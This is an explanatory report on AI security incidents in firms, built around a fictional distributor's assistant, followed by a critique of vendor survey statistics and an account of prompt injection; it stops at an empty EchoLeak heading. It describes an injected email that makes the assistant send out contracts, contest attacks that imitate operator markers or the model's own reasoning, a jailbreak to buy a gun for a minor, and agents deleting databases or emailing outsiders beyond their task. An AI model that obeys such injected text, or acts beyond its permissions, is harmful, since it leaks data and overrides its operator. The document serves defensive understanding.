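# Cybersecurity vulnerabilities in AI models and deployed AI systems, as reported by enterprises

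## What counts as a vulnerability, a security incident and an AI failure

A cybersecurity vulnerability in an AI system is a weakness that an attacker could use to read or alter the system's data, misuse its functions or disable it. The weakness may lie in the model itself, the software and servers that run it, the access a firm has given it, or the way staff use it. Firms now connect AI models to their documents, mail and customer records, and report security incidents involving those models. Most published figures on these incidents come from surveys that security vendors pay for, and the vendors do not all count the same events. IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced ‘AI-related security incident’*, a trade press article, points out that "AI incident" can mean anything from a deleted database to a tricked chatbot. These have different causes and remedies, so a total that includes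 both is hard to use.

### The parts of a deployed AI system

Staff at Marlow Components, a fictional distributor of machine parts, use an assistant that runs on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to generate new text in response to its input. Dana, who works in accounts, asks the assistant what Marlow agreed with Kestrel Tools about late deliveries and whether Kestrel owes anything.

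Dana, the user, sends her question to the application, which is ordinary software. The application checks that she has signed in and places her question below standing instructions written by Marlow, the assistant's operator. It then searches a document store, which holds Marlow's contracts and correspondence, and copies the passages that seem relevant. It combines the instructions, question and passages into one text and sends it to the model, which in Marlow's case runs on a supplier's servers. The application connects to those servers through an API, an interface that lets one program call another, and identifies itself with a secret key.

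The model only receives and returns text, so it cannot open a file or a database by itself. It can describe the penalties from the contract passage, but whether Kestrel owes money depends on delivery dates in a different system. So the model returns a short request, in a fixed format, to look up the delivery records. The application carries out the request through a connector, which is software that lets a model read from or act on another application, and sends the result back to the model as text. This repeats until the model returns an answer for Dana. If Marlow also lets the assistant email a penalty notice to Kestrel or correct a delivery record, the assistant is an agent, meaning an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools rather than only producing text as a plain chatbot does.

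Each of these steps runs under an account. Dana has hers, the application has one for the document store, and the connectors have others for the delivery records and the mail. An account, key or token used by software rather than a person is a non-human identity. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) describes such identities as often highly privileged and hard to inventory. A system's access control is the set of rules that decide who or what may use it or read its data. If the application in Marlow's assistant searches the document store with Dana's rights, it cannot return a file that she could not have opened herself. If it searches with broader rights of its own, it may copy a passage from the board papers into the text for the model, and the passage may then appear in Dana's answer.

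A deployed AI system is a model in use, together with its servers, data stores, connected tools, accounts and users. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definitions several regulators have borrowed, distinguishes between an "AI model" and an "AI system". *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) bases its scheme for reporting AI security incidents on that distinction, so a firm can record whether an attack concerned only the model, as a mathematical object, or the larger system around it.

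### From weakness to breach

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has. The over-broad search account at Marlow is an example. Brooklyn College's *Information Security* defines an exploit as a tool that misuses a vulnerability to attack a system. Against a language model, the tool may be just a well-worded prompt. A security incident is an event that compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means that someone reads what they should not, someone or something corrupts the data or the system, or people who need the data or the system cannot use it. It is an AI security incident if it affects an AI system or data that someone reached through one. A breach is a security incident in which data reaches someone not entitled to it. An AI failure is any event in which a firm's AI causes harm or loss, with or without an attacker.

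Each can happen without the next. Marlow's search account may keep its excessive rights for years without anyone asking about the board papers. As IEEE, the engineers' professional body, explains, a vulnerability does no harm without someone able to exploit it and a way to reach it. If a tester hired by Marlow finds a question that brings up the board papers, an exploit exists, but Marlow can narrow the account's rights before any outsider tries the question. An attacker may also flood the assistant with requests until it stops responding, which is an incident that exposes no data. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), from the telecoms company's yearly study of security cases of all kinds, covers more than 31,000 incidents, of which more than 22,000 were confirmed breaches. In roughly three out of ten incidents, Verizon had not confirmed that any data was disclosed.

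A breach may cause no loss beyond the time spent investigating it. Suppose the assistant's answer to an intern includes a page on next year's prices, and she tells her manager and deletes it. Confidential data has reached a person not entitled to it, but the only loss is the hours Marlow spends finding out what happened. IBM's yearly study of data breaches includes detection and escalation among its cost categories, so by that accounting hardly any breach is free of loss.

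Other organisations define some of these terms differently. NIST, the US standards agency, lists more than a dozen definitions in its glossary entry *vulnerability*, and several cover weaknesses that a person could trigger by accident as well as those that an attacker could exploit. The wider definition makes sense because a programming error that shows one user a colleague's conversation compromises confidentiality even though nobody attacked. Verizon's definition of a breach, which ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reproduces from the 2025 edition of Verizon's study, requires confirmed disclosure to an unauthorised party, so potential exposure is not enough. Under that definition, a folder left open to the internet for a month is only an incident until somebody shows that an unauthorised person opened it. Brooklyn College, by contrast, uses "breach" as another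 word for an attack.

Bieringer and colleagues describe the relation between vulnerabilities and incidents as many-to-many, meaning that one vulnerability can lead to several incidents and one incident can depend on several vulnerabilities. A firm that finds twice as many vulnerabilities in its AI systems this year as last may only have looked harder, and has not necessarily suffered more incidents.

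### Compromise and harm

All of the security terms above, from vulnerability to breach, rest on compromise. The OECD's definition of an AI incident rests on harm. As Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set it out, an AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of four kinds of harm:

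- injury to people or damage to their health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Firms will encounter harm to property most often, because Perset and Aranda count financial loss and reputational damage as harm to property. An event that could plausibly have led to harm but did not is an AI hazard, as is a near miss. Use of an AI system includes misuse, intentional or not.

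The OECD's harm test covers many events that security staff would never look at. *When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a British traffic camera that misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, after which officials fined an unrelated person. No one attacked the camera, and it lost no data. The test also leaves out some security compromises. An outsider who gets Marlow's assistant to print its standing instructions has compromised their confidentiality, but if no harm results, the event is at most a hazard in the OECD's terms.

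The test used to define an incident determines which cases a database includes. The company survey in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses the OECD definition. The AI Incident Database, which the report relies on for public cases, includes events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. The 2025 incidents described in the report include deepfake videos in which fraudsters impersonated the Chinese actor Jin Dong, and a wave of fake websites that copied the bankrupt retailer Joann Fabrics. Both meet the harm test because people lost money, but neither involved an attack on an AI system.

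Bieringer and colleagues combine the two tests. They define an AI security incident as an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and also leads to one of the OECD's harms. They would also have the reporter record the attacker's malicious intent, to make sure that the case belongs under security. This definition is demanding, and its harm test seems less reliable than its compromise test. When three of the researchers tagged five known incidents with the scheme, their tags agreed well overall, with a mean Jaccard index of 0.71 (1 means identical sets of tags and 0 means none in common). They disagreed most about how to classify harm, a subject in which two of the three had much less background than the third. Five incidents is a very small sample, but the result is what one would expect, since logs can often establish within days that an outsider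 read a file, while the resulting harm may take months to appear. Compromise is therefore the more workable test for counting security incidents. A firm that wants to know what its AI has cost it also needs the harm test, since much of that cost may come from events that involve no attacker.

Security practitioners also have to consider attackers, because a report can help them. In the usual practice described in *When it comes to AI incidents*, someone who discovers a weakness can publish it widely if attackers already know about it. If few people know, the discoverer should keep it secret until the makers have repaired their systems. Reporting a camera that misreads shirts doesn't raise this problem. ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, found the same basic split between the information needed for AI safety and for AI security while preparing *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI);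 AI Incident Reporting* (2026). It gave the standard one part for a common incident record and another for security.

### Attacks on AI, through AI and with AI, and leaks by staff

Headlines about "AI attacks" and "AI breaches" cover four different things.

An attack on AI targets the model or the system that runs it. In data poisoning, the attacker alters training data so that the model learns behaviour the attacker wants. Model extraction copies a model's abilities by querying it many times, and model inversion reconstructs sensitive training data from a model's outputs. In a jailbreak, a user's input gets a model to produce what its rules forbid. In an attack through AI, the attacker uses the assistant to reach something else, such as Marlow's contracts or mail, which the assistant can access through its connectors.

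In an attack made with AI, the attacker uses a model to write phishing messages or to imitate a director's voice. A firm can lose money to such an attack even if it has never bought an AI product. A leak by staff involves no attacker and happens when an employee puts confidential material into an AI tool. Often the tool is shadow AI, meaning that staff use it for work without their employer's approval.

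NIST's guidance keeps attacks made with AI apart from the rest. The draft Cyber AI Profile that NIST released in December 2025 deals with securing AI systems under one heading and with thwarting AI-enabled attacks under another; a third heading covers the use of AI for defence. (Readers who look for the draft will find it under NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, because the agency's project page now has "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI".)

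IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) reports that attackers used AI in one in four malicious breaches, up 56 per cent on the year before. Most of these attacks used deepfake impersonation or AI-enabled malware. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations worldwide that had suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM, which sells security products, sponsored the study and analysed the results. The figure measures attackers' use of AI, not how many victims had a weakness in their own AI systems. IBM separately counts breaches that targeted AI models or applications.

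The same finding changes meaning between reports. eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* gives it as more than one in four of the organisations that had experienced a malicious attack, which is roughly right. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) gives it as more than one in four organisations globally. Read literally, that is a far larger claim, and the study cannot support it because every organisation in the sample had had a breach. The IBM piece also changes "AI-enabled" to "AI generated".

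The figure also depends partly on respondents' judgement of whether AI was involved, so it could be too high or too low. An employee deceived by a deepfake of the chief executive can usually work out afterwards that AI was used, but a firm that finds malware on a server can seldom tell from the code whether a person or a model wrote it.

IBM found that AI-enabled breaches cost an average of $6 million, against $4.99 million for all breaches. Alston & Bird, a law firm, instead reports the gap of about $1 million as a comparison with traditional malicious attacks. With either baseline, some of the gap may reflect which industries were attacked rather than the attackers' use of AI. IBM also found that 62 per cent of AI-driven attacks struck critical infrastructure, with financial services and energy the most affected, and that breaches in financial services cost $6.3 million on average.

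Some events fit more than one category. *When it comes to AI incidents* lists a case in China in which fraudsters allegedly used AI face-swapping to get past facial recognition, so one AI system was used to attack another. Such overlaps cause few problems if whoever counts the incidents records that AI was both the tool and the target. Surveys that put everything under one label are harder to interpret. Check Point, a security vendor, asked 1,042 cybersecurity and IT professionals about "AI-related security incidents", and more than half reported one. According to IT Brew, Check Point sorted the incidents into unauthorised use of AI, AI-generated content in an attack, and sensitive data leaked to or through AI services. None of these categories is specifically for attacks on AI. Unauthorised use also need not compromise anything, since an employee who asks an unapproved chatbot for a recipe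 breaks a rule but exposes no data.

### Trying the definitions on cases

Suppose the chatbot in Marlow's web shop tells a customer that she can return a custom-made part within 60 days, although Marlow takes no returns on custom work. She buys the part because of this, and Marlow later refunds her. This is an AI failure, and it is also an AI incident under the OECD definition because money was lost. It is less clear whether it is a security incident. It might count as one because the international standard that Bieringer and colleagues use defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, and the answer was inaccurate. But Marlow's policy document and system were intact, and the model gave a wrong answer based on correct data. If an intruder had edited the policy document to allow such returns, the customer would have read the same answer, and a security incident would have caused it. The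 output alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a security incident occurred.

Next, a Marlow programmer pastes source code into a public chatbot to have an error explained. The chatbot works as its maker intended, and nobody has exploited anything. But the code is now on the servers of a company with no right to it, which makes this a breach, and a leak by staff in the fourfold division. Under Verizon's stricter rule, it is arguable whether a copy on a server counts as disclosure. If Marlow had an agreement with the chatbot's maker that allowed staff to submit code, the maker would have been entitled to receive it. Under the OECD's test, the leak is probably a hazard until some loss follows.

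An agent with access to Marlow's delivery records is supposed to remove duplicate entries but, unprompted, deletes the whole database. This is an AI failure. Under a literal reading of the definition, it is also a security incident, because the people who need the records can no longer access them. Under NIST's broader definitions, the agent's permission to delete would also be a vulnerability, triggered by accident. Bieringer and colleagues would exclude the case because there was no attacker, and for most purposes their answer is more useful. Marlow needs backups and an agent with fewer permissions, and searching for an intruder would waste effort. Including the event in security figures would also overstate how often attackers succeed. In 2026, AI agents being tested entered other companies' systems, which was a security incident for those companies and an AI failure for the companies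 running the agents.

In the last case, a stranger sends Dana an email with a paragraph telling her assistant to collect the Kestrel contracts and send them to an outside address. When Dana asks for a summary of her morning's mail, the assistant reads the paragraph and sends the contracts. This is prompt injection, which is text in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. The attack needed two weaknesses, a model that obeyed text from a stranger and a connector that allowed mail with attachments to any address. The email was the exploit. The loss of confidentiality was an AI security incident and a breach, and if Kestrel's competitors use the prices, it will also be an AI failure. The attack went through AI to reach Marlow's files. If the stranger had a model write the email, it was also an attack made with AI. Marlow could then truthfully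 report it under both of IBM's headings, and in Check Point's list it would fit under leaked data or AI-generated content.

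## How many firms report AI security incidents, and why the figures differ

Published estimates of the share of firms that have had an AI incident run from 8 per cent to 95 per cent. The low figure comes from a survey that the consultancy McKinsey runs with Stanford HAI. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) describes the latest round, which covered about 500 organisations. The high figure comes from *Responsible AI (RAI) is not just desirable, but essential*, by the IT services company Infosys, which counted everything from regulatory non-compliance to security breaches over two years. This broad definition probably helps explain why its figure is so high.

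Most of the other surveys fall in between, and security vendors paid for most of those. Tenable's *How Complexity and Weak AI Security Put Cloud Environments at Risk* (2025) presents a survey that Tenable, which sells tools for finding security weaknesses, commissioned and developed with the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit association. The CSA's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports a survey on AI agents that the vendor Token Security paid for. According to The Paypers (2026), a trade news site, 418 IT and security professionals answered it online. Check Point's *2026 Cloud Security Report* (2026) contains the question behind the vendor's 54 per cent figure. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) covers the earlier round of the McKinsey survey and a separate survey of large firms that Stanford researchers ran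 with Accenture, another consultancy.

| Survey | Run or paid for by | Sample | Date | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, earlier round | McKinsey and Stanford HAI | 759 business leaders | 2024 | AI incidents as the OECD defines them, past year | 8% |
| McKinsey, later round | McKinsey and Stanford HAI | About 500 organisations | December 2025 to January 2026 | AI incidents as the OECD defines them | 8% |
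| IBM | IBM; Ponemon Institute did the research | 602 organisations that had had a data breach | Breaches from March 2025 to February 2026 | A breach targeting AI models or applications | More than 20% |
| Tenable | Tenable, with the CSA | 1,025 IT and security professionals | Published September 2025 | An AI-related breach | 34% |
| Check Point | Check Point | 1,042 cybersecurity and IT professionals | Published May 2026 | Most significant security incident related to generative AI | 54% |
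| Stanford HAI, large firms | Accenture and Stanford | 1,500 organisations with revenue of at least $500 million | January to February 2025 | Types of AI incident, past two years | 56% named adversarial attacks |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | January 2026 | A security incident involving an AI agent, past 12 months | 65% |

### Different events and different periods

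McKinsey used the OECD definition, so its 8 per cent counts only events that did harm. Check Point asked: "What is the most significant GenAI-related security incident your organization has experienced?" Of its respondents, 22 per cent knew of none and 24 per cent suspected one but could not confirm it. Another 27 per cent called their most significant incident minor, 19 per cent moderate and 8 per cent severe. Check Point's 54 per cent combines these last three groups, so half of it comes from respondents who considered even their most significant incident minor. A manager answering McKinsey's question may have forgotten such incidents or never heard of them.

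The figures also depend on which kinds of incident are counted. Of Check Point's three categories, respondents most often named unauthorised use of AI (41 per cent), then AI-generated content in an attack (37 per cent) and leaked data (32 per cent). Only the leaks necessarily involve a loss of confidentiality through AI. About a third of respondents had such a leak if the 32 per cent is a share of all of them, but only about 17 per cent did if it is a share of those with a confirmed incident.

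But different definitions cannot explain the whole gap. In the Token Security survey, 35 per cent of the firms with an agent incident reported financial losses, or about 23 per cent of all respondents. Financial loss is a harm under the OECD definition, so those incidents should also count under McKinsey's. The two surveys ran at almost the same time, yet McKinsey's figure was only 8 per cent, even though it covered all kinds of AI and incidents with or without an attacker. The rest of the difference must come from who answered or how they understood the question.

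The different periods covered by the surveys explain little of the gap between their figures. Suppose that 8 per cent of firms have an incident each year, and that one year's victims are no more likely than other firms to have another. After two years, 1 − 0.92² = 15.4 per cent of firms will have had at least one incident, and after three years about 22 per cent. If the same firms keep having incidents, these totals will be lower. Asking about two years instead of one can therefore roughly double McKinsey's figure, but cannot raise it to 56 per cent.

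It is also unclear what period some of the figures cover. Tenable gives no period for its AI-related breaches. Neither does Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Number of AI Security Incidents*, a trade press account of the survey, although it reports that the same respondents averaged 2.17 cloud breaches over 18 months. Check Point's press release, *AI Adoption Creates Critical Cloud Security Gaps for Enterprises* (2026), places the incidents in the past year, but the printed survey question has no time limit, so respondents could have included incidents from 2024.

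### Who answered

McKinsey's latest respondents are responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment. Respondents in the earlier round worked in fields such as law, engineering, risk and finance, according to McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*. Check Point, Tenable and the CSA surveyed IT and security staff. A finance director is more likely to know about a refund that followed a chatbot's false promise, while security staff are more likely to know about a leaked key or a suspicious query. Security staff may also count more events as incidents, since logging small events is part of their job.

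A survey of professionals can also present a percentage of respondents as a percentage of firms. For example, a survey might be answered by all fifty security staff at one large firm and by the only security employee at each of fifty small firms. If only the large firm has had an incident, half the respondents will report one, although fewer than 2 per cent of the firms were affected. A survey company can prevent this by accepting only one answer per firm. Even then, a sample of security professionals will include few firms that are too small to employ security staff.

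Firms that use AI heavily are likely to be overrepresented too. In Check Point's sample, 70 per cent of firms ran generative AI in production and 64 per cent had agents at least in a pilot. Yet in Token Security's survey, 65 per cent had had an incident involving an agent. If both samples represented the same population, practically every firm with an agent would have had an incident within a year. It seems more likely that Token Security's sample included more firms with agents, or that its respondents defined agents broadly. Token Security's figure covers incidents involving "an AI agent or autonomous workflow", which could include a good deal of ordinary automation.

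The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 47 per cent of respondents had had a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year. Zenity, another AI security vendor, sponsored the survey. The CSA announced this result and the 65 per cent figure from its other survey five days apart. If the other survey's 418 respondents were a random sample, the 95 per cent margin of error on its figure would be about 4.6 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the 18-point gap unless the Zenity survey's sample was very small. The sample or the wording probably made a large difference, even though the same organisation was behind both surveys.

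Surveys also do not always make clear which firms a percentage describes. Of Tenable's respondents, 55 per cent said that their organisations used AI and a further 34 per cent were testing it. The share reporting an AI-related breach was also 34 per cent, by coincidence. If that figure covers only organisations already using AI, it amounts to about 19 per cent of the whole sample. The Accenture survey's figure of 56 per cent for adversarial attacks is similarly ambiguous. Stanford HAI published it a few pages after McKinsey's 8 per cent for AI incidents of all kinds. If the 56 per cent is a share of all 1,500 firms, attacks alone would be seven times as common as everything McKinsey counted. If it is a share only of the firms that reported some incident, it does not give an overall rate.

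IBM's figure is the easiest to misread, because all 602 organisations in its study had already suffered a data breach. IBM announced that more than 20 per cent of "organizations" reported a breach targeting AI models or applications, which sounds like one in five of all firms. Estimating the share of all firms requires multiplying by the share that had any data breach during the year, which cannot be determined from the study. If that share were 30 per cent, which is purely an assumption, the result would be 0.20 × 0.30 = 6 per cent. At 10 per cent it would be 2 per cent, and at 50 per cent it would be 10 per cent. The calculation also assumes that IBM's sample is typical of breached firms, and it omits attacks on AI that exposed no data.

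This figure is rough, but it is probably the best starting point for estimating how many firms have had their own AI attacked. IBM counts only such attacks here, while the other surveys also count shadow AI, phishing or agents' mistakes. For breaches of firms' own AI, a yearly rate in single figures therefore seems more credible than one between 34 and 65 per cent. The higher figures are better read as the share of security teams that have dealt with some problem involving AI.

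### False answers and willing respondents

Even a representative sample will contain some wrong answers. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley (2011) explain why these distort estimates most when the event is rare. They wrote about consumer fraud, but the same arithmetic applies to firms.

In a hypothetical survey of 2,000 firms, 100 (5 per cent) have had an AI security incident, and all 100 report it. If 5 per cent of the 1,900 unaffected firms also answer yes by mistake, they add 95 false reports. The survey then shows 195 affected firms, or 9.75 per cent, and about half of those reports are false. If 5 per cent of the affected firms wrongly answered no, the survey would lose only five cases, which would offset little of the overcount. In Florêncio and Herley's own example, 1 per cent of people are affected and 1 per cent habitually lie, so up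 to half of the reported cases may be invented.

Survey respondents can inflate incident figures without lying. Florêncio and Herley point out that when categories are vague, people may report experiences the survey was not about. One respondent to a US government survey of identity theft, for example, tried to report a $999,999 theft of intellectual property. A security manager asked about "AI-related" incidents might also count a phishing email that only read as if a model had written it.

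The reported rate equals *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*, where *p* is the true rate, *s* is the share of affected firms that answer yes, and *f* is the share of unaffected firms that wrongly answer yes. If *s* is 100 per cent and *f* is 5 per cent, a reported rate of 8 per cent implies a true rate of about 3 per cent, while Check Point's 54 per cent implies about 52 per cent. If the true rate were 5 per cent, more than half of the unaffected firms would have to answer wrongly to produce a reported rate of 54 per cent. Occasional false answers are therefore a serious problem for McKinsey's low figure but a minor one for the vendors' high figures, which depend much more on definitions and samples.

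Surveys can also overstate the rate of incidents if victims are more likely to respond. If victims are five times as likely as others to respond, and the event is rare, the survey will show about five times the true rate. Florêncio and Herley believe that something like this happened in a 2007 phishing survey by the research firm Gartner, which found ten times as many victims as estimates that did not rely on surveys. People who have just had trouble with AI security may well be the most likely to answer a survey about it. But affected firms would have to be more than 13 times as likely to respond as unaffected ones for this alone to turn a true rate of 8 per cent into 54 per cent, which is possible but seems unlikely.

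Florêncio and Herley conclude that "no faith whatever" can be placed in cybercrime surveys. Their strongest evidence concerns questions about money, because a respondent can report a loss of any size. In a survey of 1,000 people representing a population of 200 million, one false claim of a $50,000 loss adds $10 billion to the estimated total. One false "yes" to a yes-or-no question in a survey of that size adds only a tenth of a percentage point. Surveys of how many firms had an incident are therefore somewhat more reliable than surveys of what the incidents cost, if the question was clear and the sample reasonable.

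### Whether affected firms had more incidents

In both rounds of the McKinsey survey, 8 per cent of firms reported AI incidents. With samples of 759 and about 500, the margin of error on the change is around three percentage points, so the survey could have missed a modest rise or fall. Stanford HAI nonetheless reports an increase in the number of incidents, because the share of affected firms with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 per cent.

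These percentages are based on very few firms. Eight per cent of 759 is about 61, and 30 per cent of those is about 18 firms. In the later round, 8 per cent of about 500 is about 40, and half of those is about 20 firms. The apparent rise from 30 to 50 per cent is therefore a change from about 18 firms to about 20, out of a smaller group.

The margin of error is about 11.5 points on the 30 per cent and 15.5 points on the 50 per cent. The margin on the difference is the square root of the sum of the squares of these two margins, or about 19 points. The 20-point rise barely exceeds that, and it is not statistically significant at the conventional level after the usual correction for small samples. It is also the largest change across several answer categories, which makes it more likely to be a fluke than a change chosen in advance would be.

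The remaining answers do not suggest that affected firms had many more incidents either. The share with only one or two fell from 42 to 29 per cent, but the share with six or more also fell, from 24 to 21 per cent. Taking the middle of each range and counting "10 or more" as ten gives an average of about 4.1 incidents per affected firm in the earlier round and 4.2 in the later one. The true averages could be higher, since some firms in the top category may have had far more than ten, but the share of firms in that category fell from 11 to 8 per cent.

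The evidence for a decline in confidence is slightly stronger. The share of affected firms that rated their response to incidents as good or excellent fell from 67 per cent in the earlier round to 42 per cent in the later one. That 25-point drop exceeds its margin of error of about 19 points, but it is based on the same few dozen firms, and respondents in the two rounds had somewhat different jobs.

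### Incidents that firms do not notice

All of these surveys miss incidents that respondents do not know about. In the McKinsey survey, the share who did not know whether their organisation had had an AI incident rose from 3 to 5 per cent. If all of their organisations had had one, the latest share with an incident would be 13 per cent. In the Check Point survey, 24 per cent suspected an incident but could not confirm it. The difference may reflect how much security staff know about the gaps in their own monitoring. Only 5 per cent of Check Point's respondents had full visibility into the AI tools in use at their organisation, and only 5 per cent said that their security tools could reliably distinguish legitimate AI activity from suspicious activity.

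Some attacks on AI are harder to notice than a stolen password, which tends to lead to a login from an unusual place. If Marlow's assistant includes a passage from the board papers in an answer, the log entry looks like an ordinary question and reply, and someone has to read the reply to see that anything went wrong.

Missed incidents and mistaken reports can partly cancel out. Suppose that only half of the affected firms know about their incident, and that 5 per cent of unaffected firms answer yes by mistake. A reported rate of 8 per cent then implies a true rate of (8 − 5) ÷ (50 − 5), or about 6.7 per cent. If no unaffected firms answered yes, the same reported rate would imply a true rate of 16 per cent. Nobody has measured either error for AI incidents, so McKinsey's 8 per cent could be too high or too low by a factor of two.

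Vendors have an interest in how people treat this uncertainty. Check Point, for example, recommends better visibility as the remedy and sells products that provide it. It told the press that 78 per cent of organisations had reported "confirmed or suspected" incidents, a figure that combines the 54 per cent with a confirmed incident and the 24 per cent that were unsure. The same press release says that the 24 per cent "cannot confirm due to lack of visibility", but a firm that cannot rule out an incident does not necessarily have grounds to suspect one. If it did, most of the 22 per cent with no known incident would belong in the total too.

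However, a figure can be accurate even when its sponsor has an interest in the result. The press release that Tenable (2025) issued with its survey omits the 34 per cent figure, which the company would probably have included if it wanted to use it to alarm customers. McKinsey also sells advice on managing AI risks and would benefit from worried clients, yet it published the lowest rate of all. Sponsorship probably affects the choice of topic, the breadth of the question and the headline more than the answers.

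Respondents may also not report incidents they know about. Even if a survey promises anonymity, a manager may not want to tell an outside company that customer data has leaked. This would lower every figure in the table, probably most for serious breaches, which firms have the strongest reasons to hide.

### Legal notices and public databases

The law requires firms to disclose some incidents. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which Stanford HAI found to be the rule that most often influences how firms govern AI, requires them to notify the authorities of certain breaches of personal data. Every US state requires firms, with some exceptions, to inform people whose personal information was exposed in a breach. These duties depend on the kind of data and the risk to people, not on whether the data leaked through a database or an AI assistant.

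If Marlow's assistant sends the payroll file to a stranger, Marlow will probably have to report it. Neither kind of law applies if the assistant sends the prices agreed with Kestrel Tools, which are not personal data, although Marlow's contract with Kestrel may require it to report such leaks. Nor does either kind apply when an outsider copies a model's abilities or extracts its standing instructions. Notices under these laws would therefore undercount AI security incidents even if every firm complied, and someone would have to read each notice to find out whether AI was involved.

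Public databases rely mostly on press reports, and their counts depend heavily on how they collect them. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and had stayed below 100 a year until 2022. Human editors check each submission, which according to Stanford HAI improves the records but delays them, and skews them towards English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects incidents automatically from news in many languages. It counted a record 435 in January 2026, and its six-month average was 326 a month, about eleven times the monthly rate of the AI Incident Database.

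Both databases cover harm from AI in general, and both seem to miss most security incidents inside firms. IBM's study alone found at least 120 organisations with a breach that targeted AI models or applications. That is a third of the number of incidents of all kinds that the AI Incident Database recorded worldwide for 2025. The databases also cannot provide an incident rate, because they do not record how many firms use AI without incident. The 55 per cent rise in the AI Incident Database between 2024 and 2025 could come from more failures, wider use of AI or more news coverage.

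The databases are more useful for studying individual cases because readers can check their records, unlike anonymous survey answers. A public record usually names the system and links to reports about it, so readers can look up what happened and decide whether it was a security incident.

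## Prompt injection and why models mistake data for instructions

Dana's assistant sent out the Kestrel contracts because the model followed a paragraph in a stranger's email as if Marlow or Dana had written it. The stranger had no password and had not broken into anything.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted into numbers. It calculates how likely each possible token is to come next, given the sequence so far. Software picks one and adds it to the end of the sequence, and the calculation runs again. Marlow's standing instructions, Dana's question and her emails enter this calculation as one sequence. The architecture has no separate place for commands, so whether the model treats a sentence as an instruction depends on what it learned from similar sentences in training.

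To help models tell instructions from data, developers put markers between the operator's instructions, the user's messages and text from tools, and train models to give the operator's instructions priority. But the markers are tokens too, and training only makes models tend to follow this priority, which no other software enforces. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest in attacking AI agents, where one of the most common methods was to write text that imitated the operator's markers and then set out new rules. Variants of this method worked against every model in the contest. Other contestants imitated the model's own reasoning, so that it appeared the model had already considered and approved a forbidden step.

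Databases have a similar weakness, but it can be fixed. Suppose Marlow's web shop lets customers look up an order by its number. The program builds a command in SQL, a language for querying databases, by pasting in whatever the customer typed. A customer who types a fragment of SQL instead of a number can change the command, and may be able to read or alter the whole database. This is called SQL injection. Programmers prevent it with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the customer's text separately. The database interprets the command without the text, so it treats whatever the customer typed, even SQL, only as a value to search for.

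In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection has a similar fix. A prompt has no equivalent of the blank that a parameterised SQL query reserves for data. The application can put an email between markers and tell the model to treat it as data, but the model still processes the email the same way it processes that instruction.

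### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In direct injection, the attacker is a user who types instructions into the system. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives the example of Kevin Liu, a Stanford student who got Microsoft's Bing Chat to disclose its hidden instructions. In indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions in something the system will read later, such as an email, a document or a web page. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction for the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. Indirect injection is the greater concern for most firms, because anyone who can send them an email can attempt it.

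A user's message can contain a prompt injection that someone else wrote. For example, Dana might paste a supplier's email into the chat box for translation without knowing that it contains a hidden instruction. It is still better to call this attack indirect, because Dana is a victim and an investigation should start with the supplier's email.

Indirect injection also has a borderline case with no attacker. Kestrel's contract requires Marlow to copy all notices of late delivery to Kestrel's lawyers. Dana asks Marlow's agent only to check some dates, but it reads the clause and emails the lawyers. The model has mistaken data for an instruction, as in an attack, but the clause was written in good faith and meant for people. The same weakness caused this AI failure, but it is not a prompt injection.

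An attack is a jailbreak if it gets a model to produce output that the model's rules forbid. The security vendor Akamai writes on its page *Indirect Prompt Injection* that direct injection is "often called" jailbreaking, and the two overlap. In one scenario in the agent contest, a shopping agent's instructions stated that the user was 14 and could not legally buy a gun, but contestants playing the user got the agent to buy one. That was a jailbreak, because the rules forbade the purchase, and also a direct injection, because the user's text overrode the operator's instructions. Getting a model with no operator instructions to write malware is only a jailbreak.

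A model can get better at resisting prompt injection and worse at refusing malicious requests. Developers publish a system card with each major model to report their safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which was released in September, reports that the model matched or beat its predecessor, Opus 5, on every prompt injection test in the card. But when tested as an agent without the safeguards that Anthropic adds in production, it refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model evaluated. A firm worried about hostile emails would look at the injection tests, while one worried about its own users also needs the refusal rates.

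### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

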